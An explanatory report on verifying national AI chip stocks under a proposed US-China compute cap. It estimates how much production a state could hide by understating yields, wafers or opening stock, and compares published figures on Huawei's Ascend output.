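# Whether a Country Could Hide AI Chips from a Compute Cap by Diverting or Understating Its Own Production

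## What a compute cap counts and how domestic chips could escape the count

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing hardware that a country may hold, or on how it may use that hardware. Companies train and run the largest AI systems on thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, and governments could try to slow AI development by limiting those chips. The chips are expensive, few factories can make them, and in large numbers they need as much electricity as a town. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could link together in secret.

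Under a cap, each government would declare how many chips it has made, holds and has retired, and its rivals would have to decide whether to believe the declaration. The United Nations (2025), in a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists the size of computing resources among the claims that states may want to check. Domestically made chips are probably the hardest part of a declaration to check, because no foreign seller has a matching record. Analysts discuss China most, since it has a large AI industry and its own chip factories, but a Chinese inspector would have similar doubts about the United States.

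The check needs one count of the stock on the day the agreement begins and another of every chip that joins or leaves the stock afterwards. An error in the opening count will carry forward for years, even if new chips are tracked carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not shrink as the monitored stock grows. It therefore rejects the view, held by some people, that the opening count hardly matters because new production will soon dwarf the old stock.

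Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Scher and colleagues set that capacity at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips whose makers quote speed at another precision, they multiply speed by the number of bits, which gives the H100 a score of 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with half that score counts as 0.5 H100e, so a country with 200,000 of them has 100,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit to compare generations of chips. The unit leaves out memory, which also affects how well a chip trains AI models, but Scher and colleagues judge that speed matters more.

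### Proposals that would need the count

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a full compute cap. It was published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban training runs above 10^24 operations and keep every group of chips larger than 16 H100e in declared facilities open to inspectors. Each member would file a register of these groups within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The coalition's council, at first just the two leading governments, could also limit how many AI chips members make in a year.

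*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, released in July 2025 before formal peer review, and it doesn't propose a cap of its own. It describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper also separates declared from undeclared computing. Inspectors have to establish that declared chips did what their owner claims, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of undeclared chips. Undeclared chips can make a cap fail even if every declared chip complies with it.

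The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, released the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its scheme, called "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones (the forecasters expect to find about 98.5 percent) and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Each country would regulate its own companies and check the others' results, with no single world regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast on the plan.

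### The diplomatic position

No binding compute cap was in force in late November 2026, and Washington and Beijing had not announced one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting.

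According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither the exchange nor the channel requires a government to disclose how many chips it has.

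Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, without a major breakthrough. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails could in principle come to include a limit on hardware, but the two governments would have to build the system of declarations from scratch.

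US export controls differ from a compute cap because they restrict what sellers may ship to China, which has not itself agreed to stay under any limit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a new American effort to tighten these controls only days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump pointed to the limits of this approach on 20 November, when he said that China also makes chips and would make its own if America stopped selling. A shift to Chinese production would be unwelcome to anyone who later has to count the chips.

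### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that a fab (a chip factory) processes over several months. Fabs move wafers in batches and log each batch at every step, so their records show how many wafers of each design were started and finished. A finished wafer carries dozens of copies of the same large chip design. Machines test each copy and record whether it works, and then the fab or a partner company cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. The share that works is the yield. Every fab scraps some dies, so fewer chips normally reach customers than there were dies on the wafers. Checking whether scrap explains a particular gap requires the test records.

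In advanced packaging, the next step, a plant joins one or more working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The plant has to account for the dies and memory it receives and the finished chips it ships, and it also loses some chips along the way. HBM usually comes from a different factory, so the memory maker's deliveries provide a second, rougher measure of how many chips the plant could have finished. After a final test, the chip goes to a server manufacturer, which mounts it on a board with several others and records its serial number. Invoices and shipping papers then record the server's delivery to a data centre, where the operator enters it in an inventory, replaces parts that fail and eventually retires it.

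Scher and colleagues would have inspectors follow this whole path, from the fabrication of HBM and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly to sale and installation. Ideally, inspectors would have a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip or component at each moment. Much of its value comes from handovers between companies, because the buyer and seller both record the sale and an inspector can compare their records.

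With an imported chip, one of those sets lies abroad. If a Chinese cloud company buys processors from Nvidia, the American government can learn of the sale from Nvidia without asking Beijing. Smuggling weakens this check but doesn't destroy it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power into China through 2025. It could trace nearly 300,000 H100e of this through evidence such as indictments and investigative reporting, because the chips had started with a foreign manufacturer and somebody outside China had noticed that they were missing.

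A chip that Huawei designs and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates can go from wafer to server without crossing a border. It still leaves records at every handover, but the companies on both sides answer to the government that writes the declaration, so matching records are much weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten considers existing chips fairly easy to locate, partly because investigators can trace them through customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. That argument is much stronger for imports than for Chinese-made chips. For domestic chips, foreigners may have evidence from further upstream, such as sales of chipmaking machines or memory, which can narrow the range of possible output but not establish the number of chips.

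The American case looks different because most American AI chips start with a record outside the United States. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced processor dies at around 90 percent. Beijing might not trust records kept in Taiwan, however. Chinese inspectors would also have the same problem with chips from fabs in the United States, such as Intel's, that American inspectors would have with SMIC's.

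### Three routes out of the count

Suppose a country holds 1,200,000 H100e on the day an agreement begins, of which it made 800,000 and imported 400,000. In the first year it makes 300,000 more and destroys 20,000 worn-out ones. The invented figures below, all in H100e, compare an honest declaration with three false ones.

| | Honest declaration | Past output understated | New output diverted | Installed chips removed |
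|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Added in the year | 300,000 | 300,000 | 285,000 | 300,000 |
| Destroyed in the year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,480,000 | 1,380,000 | 1,465,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Undeclared stock | 0 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

In a material balance, inspectors check that opening stock plus additions minus removals equals the stock they find. This catches careless bookkeeping and simple theft, but a declaration will still balance if the state keeps chips out of both the books and the buildings that inspectors visit. Each line of the declaration therefore needs support from evidence that the state does not control.

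Understating past output means declaring fewer chips than the country made before the agreement. In this case, the government declares that it made 700,000 H100e instead of 800,000, while its import figure matches the foreign sellers' records exactly. Inspectors could monitor every fab from the first day of the agreement and find nothing wrong, because the missing chips were made earlier and all later counts start from the false opening stock. To expose the understatement, they would have to reconstruct production from before the agreement or find the undeclared chips.

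A country diverts new output when it makes chips after the agreement and sends them to undeclared sites. In the example, the state diverts 5 percent of a year's production. At that rate, it would have 45,000 H100e after three years. Inspectors can watch new production as it happens, unlike past production, provided the agreement lets them into the factories and they know about all of them.

The last column concerns chips already in a data centre that observers know about or the state has declared. An operator might remove 5,000 H100e and report them as destroyed, because otherwise the next stock-take would come up 5,000 short. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so a report alone would not remove them from the count. A state could also empty a data centre before filing its first declaration. This would lower the opening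 stock, as understating production does, but outsiders may already have an idea of how many chips the building held.

A country that used all three routes would hide 120,000 H100e, about 8 percent of its true closing stock. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that chips train on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, and on that basis 100,000 H100e would pass their limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours. The 5,000 H100e in the last column would pass it in a little over two days, so even the smallest of these deceptions would be serious under their draft. The AI Futures Project's forecasters can tolerate more, because they care mainly about whether a secret project could catch up with the much larger monitored ones. In either case, inspectors are least able to watch a country falsify its opening stock, and to check that number they must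 work out what the country's factories could have produced before inspections began.

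## Calculating how many AI chips a country could have made

An observer who doubts a country's count of its own chips can estimate the number from the inputs used to make them. The calculation follows the manufacturing steps in order and needs only multiplication and division, though some of the numbers are hard to obtain.

### The production formula

Start with the number of wafers that the country's fabs finished in a year. Multiplying by the number of dies that fit on each wafer gives the candidate dies, and multiplying those by the die yield gives the dies that work. Dividing by the number of dies in each chip gives the number of chips that packaging plants could start. Some of these fail in packaging, so a last multiplication by the packaging yield gives the finished chips:

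chips = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Geometry fixes the number of candidate dies. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Dividing that by the area of one die gives too high an answer, because rectangular dies leave gaps round the edge of a circular wafer. A common approximation subtracts a term for the edge:

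candidate dies ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

In this formula, d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. For a die of 665.61 square millimetres, the formula gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies per wafer. An observer can measure A on a single finished chip, so a government would gain little by lying about it. Yield is much easier to misstate, because failed dies never leave the factory and a chip bought on the open market doesn't show how many there were.

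A hypothetical country's fabs finish 120,000 AI wafers a year. Each wafer has 80 candidate dies, each chip needs two working dies, and 75 percent of chips survive packaging. The true die yield is 40 percent, but the government declares 30 percent. These figures are illustrative and not an estimate for China.

| | True die yield, 40% | Declared die yield, 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wafers finished | 120,000 | 120,000 |
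| Candidate dies | 9,600,000 | 9,600,000 |
| Working dies | 3,840,000 | 2,880,000 |
| Chips started in packaging | 1,920,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Chips finished | 1,440,000 | 1,080,000 |

The government has hidden 360,000 chips, a quarter of its true output, while reporting the correct number of wafers. Because the formula multiplies its terms, understating the wafers or the packaging yield by a quarter would have the same effect. Smaller understatements also compound, so understating both yields by a tenth would hide 19 percent of output, and neither figure would look far wrong.

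Inspectors can also run the formula backwards, as Epoch AI does to estimate how many wafers American chip designers use. In the example, each wafer actually produces 12 finished chips (80 × 0.4 ÷ 2 × 0.75), so the declared 1.08 million chips account for only 90,000 wafers. An inspector who knew the real yield would ask about the other 30,000 wafers.

### The numbers for a real chip

The example takes its die count and packaging yield from the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the die's area as 665.61 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer. Each 910C contains two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 percent of the chips survived packaging. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia assumes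 80 percent, which would add 96,000 chips to the example's true output. The example's count of eight memory stacks per chip comes from Epoch AI's figures, which are 128 gigabytes of memory for each 910C and 16 gigabytes for each HBM stack that Huawei had stockpiled.

Outsiders have had much more trouble estimating the die yield. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 percent of SMIC's AI dies worked, while CSIS's apparently well-informed sources insisted that only 20 percent did. At 20 percent, the 120,000 wafers in the example would yield 720,000 chips, half the true figure. CSIS suggests that the higher estimate may include dies that work but run below full performance. Huawei's customers have little interest in these dies, but they can still be used for computing, so the rules of a compute cap would have to specify whether a factory may count them as scrap.

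An inspector would have trouble rejecting a declared yield of either 30 or 40 percent for SMIC as implausible. CSIS notes that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to a comparable TSMC process in 2020. The trend in declared yields may be more revealing. CSIS expects SMIC's yield to rise well above 20 percent as the company adds equipment and gains practice, so a government that declared a flat yield through years of growing production would need to explain why it had not improved.

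Another comparison is with Huawei's Kirin phone processors, which SMIC also makes. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without any falls exponentially as die area increases. Epoch AI considers a case in which 70 percent of Kirin dies work, with each die measuring 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation for the 910C's die gives 18 percent, close to the figure from CSIS's sources.

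However, this comparison would do little to expose the lie in the example. A 40 percent yield on the large die corresponds to about 83 percent on the phone chip, and a 30 percent yield to about 78 percent. An observer would have to know the phone chip's yield to within a few percentage points, but CSIS could only estimate it at between 50 and 70 percent.

The formula also needs updating whenever the chip design changes. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies yield better. By the edge approximation, 143 of these fit on a wafer. At the defect density that ruins 60 percent of the larger dies, 58 percent of the smaller ones would work, so each wafer would give about 83 good dies instead of 32. An observer who kept using the 910C's numbers after the fab switched would miss more than half of the chips, even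 if nobody had lied about yield.

### Memory and packaging as checks on yield

A government can change the yield on paper, but the hidden chips still contain memory and have still passed through a packaging plant. Each of these inputs caps output separately, and the scarcest one decides how many chips the country can finish:

chips ≤ packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity, in chips started)

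Memory supply set the tightest limit on 910C production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) counts 13 million HBM stacks that China had obtained from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. It forecast that SMIC would make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could turn into chips, because memory would run short. An estimate based only on wafers would therefore have been too high.

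In the invented country, the government has to explain a discrepancy of 3.84 million memory stacks. The packaging plants started 1.92 million chips and used 15.36 million stacks, but the declaration implies only 1.44 million starts and 11.52 million stacks. The 360,000 hidden chips contain 2.88 million of the unexplained stacks, and the other 960,000 were ruined in packages that failed. If the government says that the stacks are in storage, inspectors can ask to count them. A claim that they were defective has to match the memory maker's test records.

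For chips made in 2024 and 2025, much of this evidence lies outside China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls. Samsung's delivery records could therefore help inspectors reconstruct past production. Smuggled memory weakens the check, since inspectors who miss smuggled stacks will underestimate how many chips China could have made. Epoch AI tries to estimate smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, but calls the result highly speculative.

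The memory check will probably get weaker. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, leaving Huawei more dependent on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, whose sales to Huawei may not leave any foreign record. The Ascend 950DT also has four HBM stacks instead of eight, and the 950PR probably has no HBM, so HBM deliveries would not limit how many 950PRs Huawei could make. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory, and expects it to account for half of Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

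Packaging capacity is a useful check only when it is scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that TSMC joins dies and memory through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with thousands of short connections, because ordinary packaging cannot link them densely enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98 percent of TSMC's capacity for this packaging in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. If those estimates were exact, there was almost no capacity left for undeclared chips. TSMC then expanded, and the four companies' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025.

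Those figures would help a Chinese inspector checking American chips, although TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI had to rely on industry analysts. For an American inspector in China, packaging capacity would probably set a looser limit on how many chips the country could have made. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and Epoch AI considers packaging one of the Chinese industry's strengths.

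### Machines and chemicals as checks on wafers

A fab's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, limit how many wafers it can process. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography machines at two Shanghai plants to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month. It was making only about 20,000 a month on the 7-nanometre process it uses for Ascend dies, because it lacked American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material. An estimate of its output based on lithography capacity alone would have been much too high.

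Foreign equipment makers know what they sold, but machines can later move between fabs, so sales records are better evidence about the capacity of the whole country than about the output of a particular fab. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, more than half of it from American companies. CSIS's sources said that in late 2024 and early 2025, SMIC acquired the equipment it was missing from three other Chinese sites, two of which had told American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips.

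The national ceiling leaves plenty of room to hide AI chips, because advanced fabs also make processors for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and the invented country uses only 10,000 a month for AI. If a country with SMIC's capacity mislabelled another 2,500 AI wafers a month as phone wafers, less than 6 percent of its capacity, it would hide 360,000 chips a year, as many as the false yield does. Inspectors would need wafer counts for each design, not just a total for the fab.

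The American figures have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced processor wafers in 2025, but about 87 percent of its advanced packaging and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. A small error in the wafer total could therefore lead to a large error in the estimated number of AI chips. The packaging and memory totals follow AI chip production closely.

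Inspectors could also check wafer counts against chemical supplies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that SMIC and CXMT still receive significant volumes of chemicals and materials from foreign sole-source suppliers. A fab uses these on every wafer, whether or not the dies work, so inspectors could use suppliers' records to detect undeclared wafers but not a false yield. They would also need to know how much each manufacturing process uses and how much the fab has in stock, so chemicals probably give a rougher count than memory does.

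A government that understates its yield must therefore falsify the records of its packaging plants and memory makers to match. If it also understates the number of wafers it made, that number must be consistent with the machines' operating hours and the supply of chemicals, and foreign companies have records of some of these.

### How errors combine

An outside observer's estimate of each term could be wrong. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 20 percent of the estimate for the wafer count, 25 percent for the die yield and 10 percent for the packaging yield. Each true value would then lie within one standard deviation of its estimate about two times in three. For a die yield estimated at 40 percent, that range is 30 to 50 percent.

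If the errors are independent, an overestimate in one term will sometimes offset an underestimate in another. The combined error is then smaller than the sum of 55 percent, and for a product of several terms it is approximately the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.20² + 0.25² + 0.10²) = √0.1125 ≈ 0.34

An observer whose best estimate was exactly right would therefore put the example's output at 1.44 million chips, give or take 480,000. The declared 1.08 million is inside that range, so the observer couldn't call it false. A common threshold for taking a discrepancy seriously is two standard deviations, and a declaration would have to be as low as about 470,000 chips to be that far below the estimate. An observer using this calculation could catch a government that hid two-thirds of its production, but would probably miss one that hid a quarter.

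Even 34 percent may be optimistic, because the errors may not be independent. Analysts often draw on the same industry sources, who could exaggerate both the number of wafers and the yield. If all three terms were too high or too low by one standard deviation, the estimate could range from 780,000 to 2.4 million chips. More years of data do not necessarily help. Random errors tend to cancel over time, but an observer who misjudges the yield in the same direction every year will be wrong about the three-year total by just as large a percentage. By then the invented country will have hidden more than a million chips.

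Epoch AI handles the uncertainty by giving each term a low, middle and high value and running the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges. It also estimated how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC made in 2025 by dividing the company's published revenue from them by an estimated price of $20,000 a wafer. The results were 4 to 13 percent above those of SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works. The close match is encouraging, but TSMC publishes revenue for each generation of wafer every quarter, and an observer without such accounts would probably produce less accurate estimates.

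Access to the factories would make the estimate much more precise. Suppose that production logs cut the error in the wafer count to 2 percent, die-by-die test results cut the error in the die yield to 5 percent, and the packaging plants' records cut the packaging error to 3 percent. The combined error would fall to about 6 percent, or 90,000 chips, and the missing 360,000 chips would equal four standard deviations. The test results contribute most to this improvement, since a perfect die yield alone would reduce the original 34 percent error to 22 percent, while a perfect wafer count alone would reduce it only to 27 percent. This assumes that the records are genuine, and a government has had years to alter those from before the agreement. Inspectors would still need to compare the records with deliveries of memory and materials.

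### From yearly output to the national stock

With trade shown separately, the material balance for the national stock, in H100e, is:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

Trade data can help account for imports and exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, updated in November 2026, that combines customs and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are.

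To include production in the balance, an inspector has to convert chips into H100e. In its sales data from January 2026, Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.77 H100e and its single-die predecessor, the 910B, as about 0.35. If the invented country makes 910Cs, the 360,000 hidden chips equal roughly 280,000 H100e. An agreement would have to fix the conversion method in advance, because analysts use different ones. ChinaTalk compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Epoch AI uses the 910C's 16-bit speed because the chip has no native support for one of the main 8-bit formats.

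Dies need a separate balance because they can cross a border before they are made into chips. TSMC made Ascend dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, which then had them packaged with memory. Government officials told CSIS there were more than 2 million of these dies, while SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million. An inspector who added SMIC's production to China's imports of finished chips would have missed all of them. The difference between the two estimates alone is enough for up to 450,000 910Cs before packaging losses, which is more than the false yield hides in the example.

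A count on any given date can also miss chips that are unfinished or unsold. In Epoch AI's model, a chip reaches its buyer about ten weeks after the fab finishes the wafer. The invented country would normally have about 277,000 chips' worth of dies in that pipeline, and an agreement that counted only finished chips on its first day would miss them. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 of its H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which a count based on sales would have missed.

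For American companies, published accounts can fill some of these gaps. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, slower chips it designed for China, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divided the loss by the estimated cost of making each chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, in line with independent reports. A Chinese inspector could repeat this calculation from public documents, though Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's auditors.

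### National output and world compute

The share of the world's computing power that a country hides equals the share of its own computing power that it hides multiplied by its share of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. If China left a quarter of that stock out of its declaration, it would hide about 1.25 percent of the world total. That is nearly 190,000 H100 equivalents, based on the world total of 15 million reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Reporting a falsely low yield at Chinese fabs would hide less, because many of the chips that Chinese companies own are imports.

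The same caution applies to a single year's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. A quarter of that is 220,000 H100e, or about 1 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make.

China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch AI database but measures computing in gigawatts of electrical power, and puts the share at about 11 percent. Many of the chips in China need more electricity for the same amount of computing. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 uses 700 watts, while the same computing capacity takes about 1,130 watts with 910Bs and nearly 2,700 with H20s. Multiplying a hidden quarter by the 11 percent share would give 2.75 percent of the world's AI power, more than twice the hidden chips' share of the world's computing capacity.

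According to Patel and colleagues, the United States has more than 70 percent of the world's computing power, so it could hide the same 1.25 percent of the world total by understating its own stock by less than 2 percent. An understatement that small would fall within the 6 percent uncertainty that the example assumes even when inspectors have full factory records. To keep hidden computing power below the same absolute limit in both countries, Chinese inspectors would need to count American chips far more accurately than American inspectors would need to count Chinese ones.

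## Outside estimates of past production and the room they leave for understating it

Published estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000. A government that wanted to understate its past output could find an expert estimate close to almost any number in between. But some estimates count capacity rather than output, or dies rather than finished chips, and the range narrows a good deal when these are separated.

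### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest figure came from the US Commerce Department. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* describes this as the most China could produce, so the figure was a forecast of capacity. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares it with a range of 300,000 to 400,000 from sources familiar with Huawei's plans.

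In September 2025 Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 in 2025. According to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, which implies about 750,000 for 2025.

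| Source | When | What the number measures | Huawei chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Capacity, forecast | 200,000 at most |
| Sources familiar with Huawei's plans, via McGuire | By December 2025 | Planned output | 300,000–400,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Shipments, partly forecast | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Output, in retrospect | 800,000 |
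| Wall Street Journal, via 聯合新聞網 | 2026 | Shipments, implied by "twice" | about 750,000 |

The last three numbers differ by only about 7 percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. Epoch AI starts its memory calculations from the same count of 13 million stacks as Patel and colleagues, and the newspaper's "twice" may be a round number.

Kessler may have been counting only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would explain part of the difference. CSIS's figures for SMIC can't resolve the rest. At 16 working dies per wafer, two dies per chip and 75 percent survival in packaging, each wafer yields six finished 910Cs. SMIC would have needed about 2,800 wafers a month to make 200,000 of them, or 14 percent of the 20,000 advanced wafers it was processing each month in late 2024. It would have needed about 10,000 a month to make everything Patel and colleagues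 count for 2025. SMIC had enough capacity for either total, so the answer depends on how it divided its wafers between AI chips and other products.

Capacity figures can also imply far more chips than anyone made. According to CSIS, SMIC was aiming for 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. CSIS calculates that this would be enough for 400,000 910Cs a month, before packaging losses, if SMIC made nothing else. After those losses, a year at that rate would give 3.6 million chips, 18 times Kessler's figure. CSIS thinks it unlikely that SMIC would devote all of its capacity to Ascends. The capacity estimates are fairly consistent with each other. The Wall Street Journal's figure for 2025 was about 30,000 advanced wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 by December, and if it grew steadily to that level from 20,000, it would have averaged 32,500 for the year.

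Numbers also change as writers repeat them. McGuire applies Kessler's 200,000 to all of China, although Kessler was speaking about Huawei. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but in its September report the firm estimated 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 as the number that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026. McGuire's own "very aggressive" assumption for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which he described as double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later adopted the same number as its ordinary estimate.

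### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 look even further apart. McGuire projected one million Huawei chips in his middle case and two million in his high case, while Epoch AI's median is 1.5 million. All of these are several times the number that Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory could support. But Epoch AI's total includes 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM, which is close to Patel and colleagues' figure. The rest are 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or previously smuggled HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM.

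Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. If an agreement excluded the 950PR from its definition of an AI chip for the same reason, the cap would not cover about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, even if all production were reported accurately.

Confusing dies with chips can cause an error nearly as large. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. With two dies in each chip, that is enough for at most 800,000 chips, even though the die count looks close to the 1.5 million chips in the Wall Street Journal.

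A national count must also include designers other than Huawei. Cambricon, another Chinese company, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the computing power that China's chipmakers produce. Under that assumption, the national total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100e.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

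Huawei had planned to make a 7-nanometre AI chip at TSMC in 2020, but US restrictions cut it off that year. It got around them by having other companies order its 910B and 910C dies, which TSMC shipped to China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, which it calls a shell company, and says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers this way in 2024. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues named Bitmain and Sophgo, along with "many other established Chinese design firms". According to CSIS, a Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei.

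Analysts who knew about the trade thought at first that it was small. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers from TSMC, a low volume compared with what SMIC was making for it. In September 2025 they estimated that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million dies, and said the company would have made far fewer Ascends in 2024 and 2025 without them. At 80 dies per wafer, that many dies would require at least 36,000 wafers, and more if some dies failed.

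As a rough check, $500 million spread over 36,000 wafers comes to nearly $14,000 each. If each wafer cost $10,000 instead, the same money bought 50,000 wafers with 4 million candidate dies, of which about 73 percent worked. An inspector with TSMC's invoices and test records wouldn't need to estimate these figures.

CSIS's lower figure of 2 million dies, all held by Huawei, would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, or 750,000 if a quarter fail in packaging. Those 750,000 chips equal about 580,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. With 2.9 million dies and the same failure rate, Huawei could finish nearly 1.1 million chips, or about 840,000 H100e.

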